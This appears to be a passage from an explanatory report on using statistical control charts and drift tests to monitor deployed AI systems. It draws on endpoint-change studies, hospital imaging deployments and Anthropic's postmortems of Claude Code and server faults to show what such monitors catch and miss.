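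A permutation test then checks whether S could be due to chance. It pools all 2N replies, splits them at random into two new sets of N, and recalculates S. After many random splits, the p-value is the share of splits in which S was at least as large as the original. The test doesn't require a normal distribution, but it assumes that the replies are exchangeable when nothing has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, some altered by only a single step of further training. S was higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. The equivalent figure was 87.8% for a test based on 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for one that compared longer answers. The lead over the algebra test is within the margin of error. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities, $332 with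 the algebra questions and $146 with longer answers.

They then followed 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025, using a stricter alarm rule instead of the permutation test. At each check, the rule calculates S for two adjacent windows of 24 samples. It raises an alarm only if S is at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 samples and also above 1.0. They chose the relative condition to avoid false alarms on noisy endpoints and the absolute one to ignore small shifts.

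| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
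| Total | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Each hosting company runs these models on its own hardware and software, and may compress them to save money, so they may be less stable than users might expect of models that anyone can download.

### What so strict a rule can miss

The limit had to be somewhat strict, because hourly checks over 42.8 endpoint-years make about 375,000 comparisons. If S followed a normal distribution, a limit three standard deviations above the mean would give about 500 false alarms, far more than the 37 alarms the study reported. A limit at 4.6 standard deviations would reduce the expected number to about one. S probably isn't normally distributed and may need a higher limit, but a limit of 12 still misses a wide range of real changes.

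The two conditions may also be hard to meet at the same time. After a sudden change, new replies gradually fill the later window, so S climbs for 24 samples and raises the running mean and standard deviation as it does. Suppose that one new reply arrives per check, that the running figures use the 100 values of S up to the previous check, and that nothing else varies. The third value of S after the change is then 13 standard deviations above the running mean, but the fourth is only 11 above it, and later ones are closer still. S would therefore have to pass 1.0 by the third check, when only an eighth of the change has reached the window's average. This would require a full change of about 8, which means typical probabilities changing by a factor of 3,000. A gap between the 100 reference values and the current one would avoid this problem.

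Gradual changes are even harder for the rule to detect. Each check compares one window with the one before it, so a shift spread over several weeks produces only a small S each time. The rule would also miss changes that don't affect the first token, such as a tendency to write shorter answers.

The absence of alarms on those 19 OpenAI endpoints is therefore good evidence against frequent, abrupt, large changes, but weaker evidence that nothing changed. If changes large enough to trigger the rule occurred at a rate of 0.43 per endpoint-year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no alarms in 6.9 endpoint-years. One of the 19 endpoints was the GPT-4o version that Tschisgale and Wulff tested during the same months. The two results are compatible because 24 hourly samples cover a whole day and largely average out a daily cycle.

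Nobody outside the vendors knows how many of the 37 alarms were right. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably cosmetic, since the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Without a record of the true changes, researchers can't calculate the false-alarm rate or the share of changes that the rule missed.

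### Evidence from answers alone

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. At temperature T, a gap of d between their scores gives the leading token a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). If d is 0.01, that probability is 50.2% at a temperature of 1 but 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model can therefore turn an even split into near certainty, which a few short answers can reveal.

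They watched 53 endpoints for 23 days, sending up to five such prompts three times each per day. They counted a change only if the distance from the baseline stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. This AND rule across time filters out brief disturbances, but it can't count changes in the first or last few days. They found eight changes, one of which matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different one.

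Eight changes in 3.3 endpoint-years is almost three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two studies used different endpoints and rules, and this one used endpoints chosen for their low price, so the difference doesn't show that models became less stable. Both studies suggest that a company renting an open-weight model from a hosting service should expect changes within a year or two, and possibly within months.

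Short studies can miss drift that develops slowly. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, repeatedly asked models which brands to buy and compared the first half of the answers with the second. The main statistical test detected no drift in any of the 15 combinations of model and prompt, but the whole run lasted 36 minutes. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method, and the current version of the paper withdraws several earlier results that came from synthetic data.

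The same paper shows how one faulty test can make an OR rule unreliable. Its protocol flags drift if any of three tests does. Żatuchin applied it to another team's data, in which ChatGPT had answered politically neutral questions 100 times each. Of 180 combinations, the first test flagged none, the second flagged one, and the third flagged 142. The third test's uncertainty estimate was far too low when answers hardly varied, so it flagged trivial differences as drift. Running each test separately on data with no expected drift would have exposed the problem before the team combined the tests.

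### Changing use, fixed limits and moving limits

The outputs of a deployed system can change even when its model doesn't. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied this in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* by simulating five AI agents that used the same language model but had separate memories of questions and answers. The agents asked one another questions and stored the replies. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and 10 had correct answers that changed from time to time.

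Agents that kept their first answers soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions. Agents that kept updating their memories did much better, but updating also moved their answers away from the early ones. Helm and colleagues reduced the whole group's behaviour to one number per step and charted it against fixed and moving limits. The fixed limits, calculated from steps 100 to 300, triggered repeated alarms as the agents learned. When the limits were recalculated at each step from the previous 200, the number mostly stayed within them.

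The alarms from the fixed limits were false only in that nobody needed to act on them. The output distribution had changed, as it should have. Moving limits avoid such alarms by redefining normal behaviour as whatever the system has done recently.

Limits recalculated from a moving window can miss a lasting shift. Helm and colleagues prove that, for independent points, the chance of an alarm returns to the ordinary false-alarm rate once the window contains only points from after the shift. Suppose the company with the chatbot recalculated its three-sigma limits every day from the previous 50 days. After a one-sigma rise in refusals, it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of an alarm before the window contained only days from after the rise. With fixed limits, the chance within 50 days would be 68%, and the chart could still detect the rise later. Moving limits can also adjust to slow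 harmful changes without raising an alarm.

A team can often avoid the choice by charting something that should stay constant. In the simulation, it could use fixed limits for answers to the 40 permanent questions and chart the share of answers to the other ten that are currently correct. Learning would then raise that share without changing the first chart. If no such measure exists, the team could use moving limits for daily alarms and also compare each month with the original baseline.

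The simulation shows that this problem can arise, but not how often it does. It covers five agents with simple memories, and real customers don't behave like them. Studies that repeat a fixed question don't measure the stability of live use either, so each company has to measure it from its own traffic.

### When to restart a baseline

A known and intended update is a good reason to set a new baseline, but the company has to decide first whether the new behaviour is acceptable. If the vendor announces a new version and still offers the old one, the company can decide by sending both the same probes and reading a sample of the answers where they differ. It should then keep the old limits on file and collect new data for as long as it did the first time.

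Frequent updates leave little time to collect a baseline. At the log-probability study's average rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, a service would be within 25 days of its last change about 6% of the time and within 100 days about 21% of the time. At the rate for Fireworks, the figures are 14% and 45%, so a team that needs 100 daily points for reliable limits would lack them almost half the time. Hourly probes produce points faster, but the baseline still has to cover several weeks if the model's behaviour varies by day of the week.

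*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a tool that collects 800 very short answers to fixed prompts every few hours. It compares the embeddings of each new set with those of a baseline set and accumulates evidence of a difference. When the evidence passes a threshold, the tool records a change and restarts automatically with the latest set as the new baseline.

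In controlled tests, the tool detected most changes at the next check, including a new model version and a switch to less precise arithmetic. It took 18 checks to detect a small reduction in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6. In live use, the tool recorded a change for one hosting company in December 2025, and the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

Restarting the baseline suits this tool, which is meant to log when an endpoint changes, but it would defeat the purpose of a monitor meant to protect users. Suppose a fault raises a chatbot's refusal rate from 4.0% to 5.2%. The chart signals an alarm, the company restarts the baseline without finding the cause, and 5.2% becomes normal. After two more such increases and restarts, the chart is in control at 7.6%, almost double the original rate.

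Restarting after a false alarm causes a different problem, because the new baseline may begin with an unusual point. In the simplest case, the baseline is a single point that is three sigma high by chance. If the team allows for the randomness of both points by setting limits at three standard deviations of their difference, the next ordinary point has about an 11% chance of raising an alarm, compared with the intended 0.27%.

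Some endpoints may never become stable. In November 2025, Stability Monitor recorded a change at nearly every check of one model at the hosting company DeepInfra, but none at the company that had developed the model. Leshin and colleagues note that providers may spread requests across different machines, which can make an endpoint permanently variable. If requests alternate between two kinds of machine, outputs from one kind will look like a change when compared with a baseline from the other. A baseline that covers both would describe the service better, provided the mixture is steady.

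After an unexplained alarm, the company should keep the existing baseline and treat the alarm as unresolved. It can restart with a new baseline once it knows the cause, has judged the new behaviour acceptable and has reason to expect it to last. If the alarm was false, the existing baseline is still the best one available.

### When "in control" is a usable description

A team can treat a model's outputs on fixed probes as "in control" if it has measured their ordinary variation over several whole weeks and knows of no change to the model or its settings since then. Pinning the model version makes a change less likely but doesn't rule one out, so the team also needs a separate check for changes in the served model. The baseline period has to be long enough to give reliable control limits and short enough to fit between updates, which may be impossible on some hosting services.

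For live traffic, the company also has to know that its mix of requests is steady, or record the mix well enough to adjust for it. It should state which traffic and which period the baseline covers. If the chatbot opens to customers in a new country, for instance, last month's limits don't describe normal outputs for those customers, even if the model hasn't changed.

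## What monitors have caught and missed in use

A review by Naveed and colleagues found that published evaluations of monitors in live use are rare. Two hospital groups have described charts that were running alongside working AI systems when real faults occurred, and a third tested a monitor on stored X-rays. For language models, the best evidence comes from coding assistants, whose users complain in public and whose vendors sometimes explain what went wrong.

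### Organ outlines for radiotherapy

Before radiotherapy, hospital staff outline the organs on a patient's scan so that they can aim the radiation away from healthy tissue. At the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, a model draws the outlines and staff correct them. Van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025) charted how much staff changed in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*. Over six months, they collected 3,093 of the model's outlines and compared each with the version the doctor approved. They used two measures of overlap, one of the distance between the edges, and one of the length of outline that staff redrew.

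They adapted three of Nelson's rules to the four measures.

| Looking for | Condition on one measure | Measures that must meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | One point outside two-sigma limits | At least three of four |
| Shift | Nine successive points on one side of the centre, with a tolerance of 0.5% | Any one of four |
| Trend | Six successive rises or falls | Any one of four |

The outlier rule flagged 93 outlines, or 3.0%, and the team traced 12 of these to human error. The 3.0% is little evidence of how well the model performs, because the team calculated the limits from the monitoring data. Limits set this way put up to about 4.6% of points outside them on each measure, however good or bad the outlines are. If the four measures were independent, three of them would flag the same outline only about once in 2,700 outlines. This happened far more often because all four measure the same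 correction.

The shift rule raised 16 alarms. Four concerned the humerus, the upper arm bone, and all four came after the hospital upgraded its planning software and the average correction moved outside the control limits. The chart had detected a real fault that nobody had planted. Staff noticed the same drop in quality in their daily work at about the same time, so the chart may not have given them extra warning.

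The other 12 shifts were temporary and stayed within the limits. Nine points in a row fall on one side by chance about once in 511 points. Across 3,093 outlines, chance would produce about six false alarms if the four measures always moved together and 24 if they were independent, though the tolerance would reduce both figures. Chance could therefore explain all 12 shifts. The trend rule raised one alarm, for the brainstem, and no lasting change followed. Thus 13 of the 17 alarms about successive points were not followed by a lasting change. One such alarm every two weeks is probably tolerable for a department with about 30 structures to watch.

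Van Acht and colleagues did not test the rules' sensitivity, so the number of missed faults is unknown. The shift rule did not flag one apparent change, a fall in the number of heart outliers after the same upgrade. The chart also depends on staff correcting poor outlines. If staff began to accept them, the corrections would shrink and the model would appear to improve.

### Chest X-rays from the archive

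*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of live monitoring at two British hospital trusts. The researchers ran 898 stored chest X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other through two commercial AI products. They planted no faults, and neither vendor updated its product during the study. Unlike the breast-imaging experiments, which introduced a known change, this study therefore can't show how well the monitor detects a fault.

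Each finding that a product could report was monitored with risk-adjusted CUSUMs that allowed for the patient's age and sex. One chart tested for a doubling of the odds of a positive result and another for a halving. Each chart's threshold was set by simulation to give about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Most charts stayed in control, but four raised alarms. One product began reporting a type of lung opacity more often and two features of the aorta less often, and the other reported more masses in the centre of the chest. All four alarms could be due to chance. If each product reported 20 findings, for example, there would be 80 charts and four false alarms on average. Luis and colleagues acknowledge not correcting for the number of charts.

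They also used Hotelling's T² on image embeddings to find unusual X-rays, and it flagged 78 of 898. Their method of setting the threshold flags slightly under 10% of any collection, so the count isn't informative. They report that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, such as poor positioning. But they had looked for images with artefacts when choosing the sample, so the 90% should be compared with the rate of quality problems among the unflagged images.

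The study's clearest change was in how often readers agreed with the AI. Four readers at each trust decided whether to accept the AI's results on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions. At the second trust, a regression on all four readers showed that agreement rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. Separate CUSUM charts for each reader raised no alarm. One reader's agreement was rising towards the limit and another's was falling, but 180 decisions per reader were too few to confirm either trend. Without true diagnoses, nobody can say whether the readers were becoming too trusting or had learned that the AI was usually right.

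The monitor kept raw data for only 30 days. The team tried to retrieve the second trust's data after that period, so the charts of X-rays and AI findings cover only one trust.

### Run counts at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic's radiology department runs 17 algorithms it developed itself, more than 10,000 times a week in total. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the department monitors them. Some of the department's most useful charts show only how many times each algorithm ran in a week.

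The count fell to zero for two algorithms. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, stopped receiving images after staff changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan. A change in the computer systems had cut off images to the other, which outlines the prostate. Before the department expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such failures from radiologists who were waiting for results. A third chart, of how often radiologists accepted or rejected results, showed a sudden peak because a new user had been responding to the wrong algorithm's output.

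These faults were real but large. The nerve-fibre algorithm runs about 29 times a week, so a week with no runs is obvious without a control chart. A partial failure would be much harder to see. If the weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the lower three-sigma limit is just under 13. If a fault blocked a fifth of the images, the weekly count would take more than two years on average to fall below that limit.

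The department's algorithm for outlining arteries in the head and neck crashed on some scans. Specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. The monthly failure rate climbed during much of 2024, but its running average stayed below 5%, and each reported crash looked like a separate problem. The annual review compared failures by scanner type and found that many came from a new kind of CT scanner. Further comparisons showed that the algorithm could not handle the very large images and thin slices that those scanners often produce. The department then stopped sending it such images.

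Cook and colleagues show what simple charts can find, but they don't report how many alarms were false, so we can't tell how much work the charts take to run.

### A daily test of Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's program for writing and editing software with its Claude models. In January 2026, the independent group MarginLab published a tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks every day. qwesr123 writes in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* that the tracker is meant to detect statistically significant declines. The tracker always uses the newest release of Claude Code, so it tests the program and the model together.

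MarginLab calculates the pass rate over the latest day, week and month and tests each for a significant difference from a baseline. This is an OR rule over overlapping windows. The figures in the table were calculated as if the runs were independent and the baseline of 58% were exact.

| Window | Runs | Smallest significant fall | Chance of detecting a lasting 4-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 14 points | 8% |
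| Week | 350 | 5.2 points | 33% |
| Month | 1,500 | 2.5 points | 88% |

The daily test adds many false alarms and almost no sensitivity to small changes. Even if nothing changes, it has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days. On any one day, the chance of a false alarm in at least one of the three windows is about 13%, slightly less than for three independent tests because the windows share data.

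Testing accumulating results every day causes a similar problem. The documentation for ABTestly, a tool for comparing versions of a website, describes 20,000 simulated experiments in which the two versions were identical. A single test at the end gave false positives in 4.8% of them. Testing every day for 28 days and stopping at the first significant result gave false positives in 27.7%.

In late January, the tracker reported a significant fall in the monthly pass rate, from 58% to 54%. The result was based on 655 runs, less than half of a full month's. If the baseline is treated as exact, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or 1.9 points, so the 4-point fall was just over the 3.8 points needed for significance.

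But the baseline is also an estimate. If it also came from 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points, and the fall would have to exceed 5.4 points to be significant. For a 4-point fall to remain significant, the baseline would need roughly 6,000 runs, or four months of daily tests.

The usual formula for sigma assumes that runs are independent, and if they aren't, its result could be too high or too low. If the tasks are the same every day, the formula may overstate sigma, as it did for the hospital's 50 fixed cases. With 25 tasks that always pass, 17 that always fail and eight that pass half the time, the daily standard deviation is 2.8 points instead of 7.0, and a 4-point fall over 655 runs would be strong evidence of a change. But if the true pass rate normally varied by 4 points from day to day, the same fall would no longer be significant, even with an exact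 baseline. MarginLab could settle this by estimating sigma from the daily totals and checking which tasks had changed.

### The fault of January 26

An engineer on the Claude Code team replied publicly to the tracker's report. He wrote that Anthropic had introduced a fault on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28, as soon as the team found it. The fault was in the harness, the part of Claude Code that gives the model its instructions and tools.

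This shows that something went wrong for about two days, which isn't enough to confirm the alarm. A 4-point fall over 655 runs means 26 fewer passes than expected. The fault was present for at most three daily tests, or 150 runs. To account for the whole fall, it would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by about 17 points, from 58% to 41%. The fault also can't explain any decline before January 26. Recalculating the monthly rate without those three days would show whether there was still a decline to explain.

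*Did They Nerf Claude?*, another public tracker, gives Claude models 50 science questions twice a day. Its makers removed 27 runs, 21 of them because the account had reached its usage limit or the servers had partly failed. Counting unanswered questions as wrong would have created false alarms. But server trouble may also make the completed answers worse, and removing those runs could hide this. Charting the number of incomplete runs separately would keep the information.

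### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail how three faults in the company's servers made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | August 5 | Some short requests went to servers meant for very long ones | September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Occasional wrong tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers | September 2 |
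| Compiler fault | August 25–26 | The server sometimes dropped the most likely next token | September 4–12 |

The routing fault at first sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Once that happened, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

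Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately link them to that day's traffic change. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

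Anthropic's own evaluations also missed the decline. The company says it relied too much on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that records only whether the finished program works will miss a bad token that the model later corrects.

A more specific measure would have helped detect the corrupted output. Suppose one English answer in 100,000 normally contains unexpected foreign characters, and a fault raises this to one in 1,000. A daily check of 5,000 answers that raises an alarm when two or more contain such characters would detect the fault on 96% of days and give a false alarm on about 0.1% of days without the fault. The fault might hardly change the overall pass rate. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

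Some faults were also short. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a notice that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours. A daily test would have had two or three chances to detect the problem.

### How dilution hides a partial fault

Suppose Claude normally passes 60% of a set of tasks, but only 40% when the routing fault sends requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the effect, so the 20-point loss is an assumption. With 0.8% of requests on the wrong servers, the overall pass rate falls by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 points.

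To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of d at the two-sided 5% level, with an exact baseline p, a team needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d²

graded outputs. For p = 0.6 and d = 0.0016, n is about 735,000. At 50 a day, collecting them would take 40 years. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, where the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%, the team would need 14.5 million.

The required sample shrinks with the square of the share of requests that have the fault. When that share rose from 0.8% to 16%, the overall fall grew to 3.2 points and the required sample dropped to about 1,840. A vendor with automatic grading could have collected that many, but the peak lasted only an hour. A public tracker with 50 tasks would have had little chance of detecting the fall.

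Changing the alarm rule can't solve this problem. A shift of 0.16 points is 0.02 sigma on a chart with 50 outputs a day. Even with 2,400 outputs a day, it is 0.16 sigma, which is too small for a CUSUM to detect quickly.

### Separate charts for servers and features

If the team could chart the misrouted requests separately, it would see the full 20-point fall and need only 47 graded outputs. Finding 47 misrouted requests by sampling all traffic at random would take about 5,900 outputs, still 125 times fewer than the overall chart needs. A team that knows which server handled each request can find them with a smaller sample by drawing equally from every server type.

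The drawback is the number of charts. To keep the total false-alarm probability at 5%, the team can divide that 5% equally among the charts. The table assumes that one group contains all the misrouted requests and no others.

| Charts | False-alarm probability per chart | Outputs per chart | Total outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall | 5% | 735,000 | 735,000 |
| 10 groups | 0.5% | 80 | 800 |
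| 100 groups | 0.05% | 112 | 11,200 |
| 1,000 groups | 0.005% | 144 | 144,000 |

Guarding against the extra false alarms that come with monitoring many groups adds little work per chart. Most of the extra work is collecting enough outputs for each group.

However, the groups have to match the fault. The 2025 fault affected short requests on servers meant for long ones. If misrouted requests made up only a tenth of a server group's traffic, the group's pass rate would fall by 2 points, and the team would need about 4,700 outputs from that group alone to detect the drop, even before correcting for the number of charts. Nobody could have known in advance that this combination of request length and server type would matter, but checking that each request had reached the right kind of server would have found the fault without grading any answers.

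Splitting outputs into groups also makes a general decline harder to detect. If the pass rate falls by 4 points in every group, one overall chart with 1,176 outputs has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the team spreads the same outputs over ten group charts, the chance that at least one raises an alarm is about 24%. In the X-ray study, a trend visible across all four readers likewise did not trigger an alarm on any reader's individual chart.

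Keeping the overall chart alongside the group charts is a good compromise. The team could give half of the 5% to the overall chart and split the other half among the ten group charts. The overall chart would then have a 71% chance of detecting the general decline, and each group chart would need 90 outputs instead of 80 to detect the partial fault. For continuous monitoring, 11 daily charts with three-sigma limits would give a false alarm about every 34 days. Limits at about 3.7 sigma would reduce this to the usual one a year.

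### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Users complained about Claude Code again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make Claude Code faster. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it kept deleting it for the rest of the session. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
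- On April 16, it told the model to write shorter answers. This made the code worse, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic again found the early complaints hard to separate from normal variation. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The company's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Requests sent through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so probe prompts sent that way would have shown no drift. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) also stresses that the harness, not the models, was at fault.

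A benchmark that starts a new session for each task and works without a long break cannot trigger the idle-session bug, however many tasks it runs. A chart comparing sessions resumed after an idle hour with other sessions might have revealed it quickly. Anthropic's staff also had trouble reproducing the bug because two unrelated experiments interfered, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions.

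The prompt instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points from a baseline of 60%, detecting it with 80% probability takes about 2,100 graded outputs. At 50 tasks a day, that would take six weeks, but the instruction was in use for four days.

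The change in reasoning effort was a different kind of failure, because Anthropic made it deliberately and its own tests had already shown slightly lower performance. A control chart could have confirmed the drop but not shown whether the extra speed was worth it, and users decided that it wasn't.

### Measurements and complaints from users

One user also tried to measure the decline by analysing saved Claude Code sessions, and concluded that the amount of reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. The head of Claude Code, posting as bcherny, replied that a setting now hid the reasoning from saved sessions, which probably distorted the analysis. He also said that two real changes had occurred: the newest model had begun deciding for itself how long to reason in February, and Anthropic had lowered the default effort in early March. Fortune (2026) reported the same two changes in mid-April.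 The March change came too late to explain the fall, so the available explanations are the February change and the hidden reasoning. The analysis can't separate them because both would reduce the amount of reasoning in saved sessions.

Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples allowed it to find and fix the problems. But seven weeks passed between the first change and the company's full explanation. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame.

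A vendor can't assume that every complaint reflects a fault, though. Willison observed in 2025 that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. News coverage and users repeating one another also make complaint counts overdispersed and correlated from day to day, and a chart of the complaint rate would have to allow for this.

Anthropic now plans a more gradual rollout for changes that might reduce quality. The slower rollout could also make a drop in quality easier to detect, because the company could compare users who have the change with those who don't on the same days. Server load, weekly cycles and public complaints would affect both groups, and the company would not need a baseline from an earlier month. The comparison needs more data because both pass rates are estimates. Detecting a 3-point fall from 60% with 80% probability would take about 4,200 graded outputs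 in each group.
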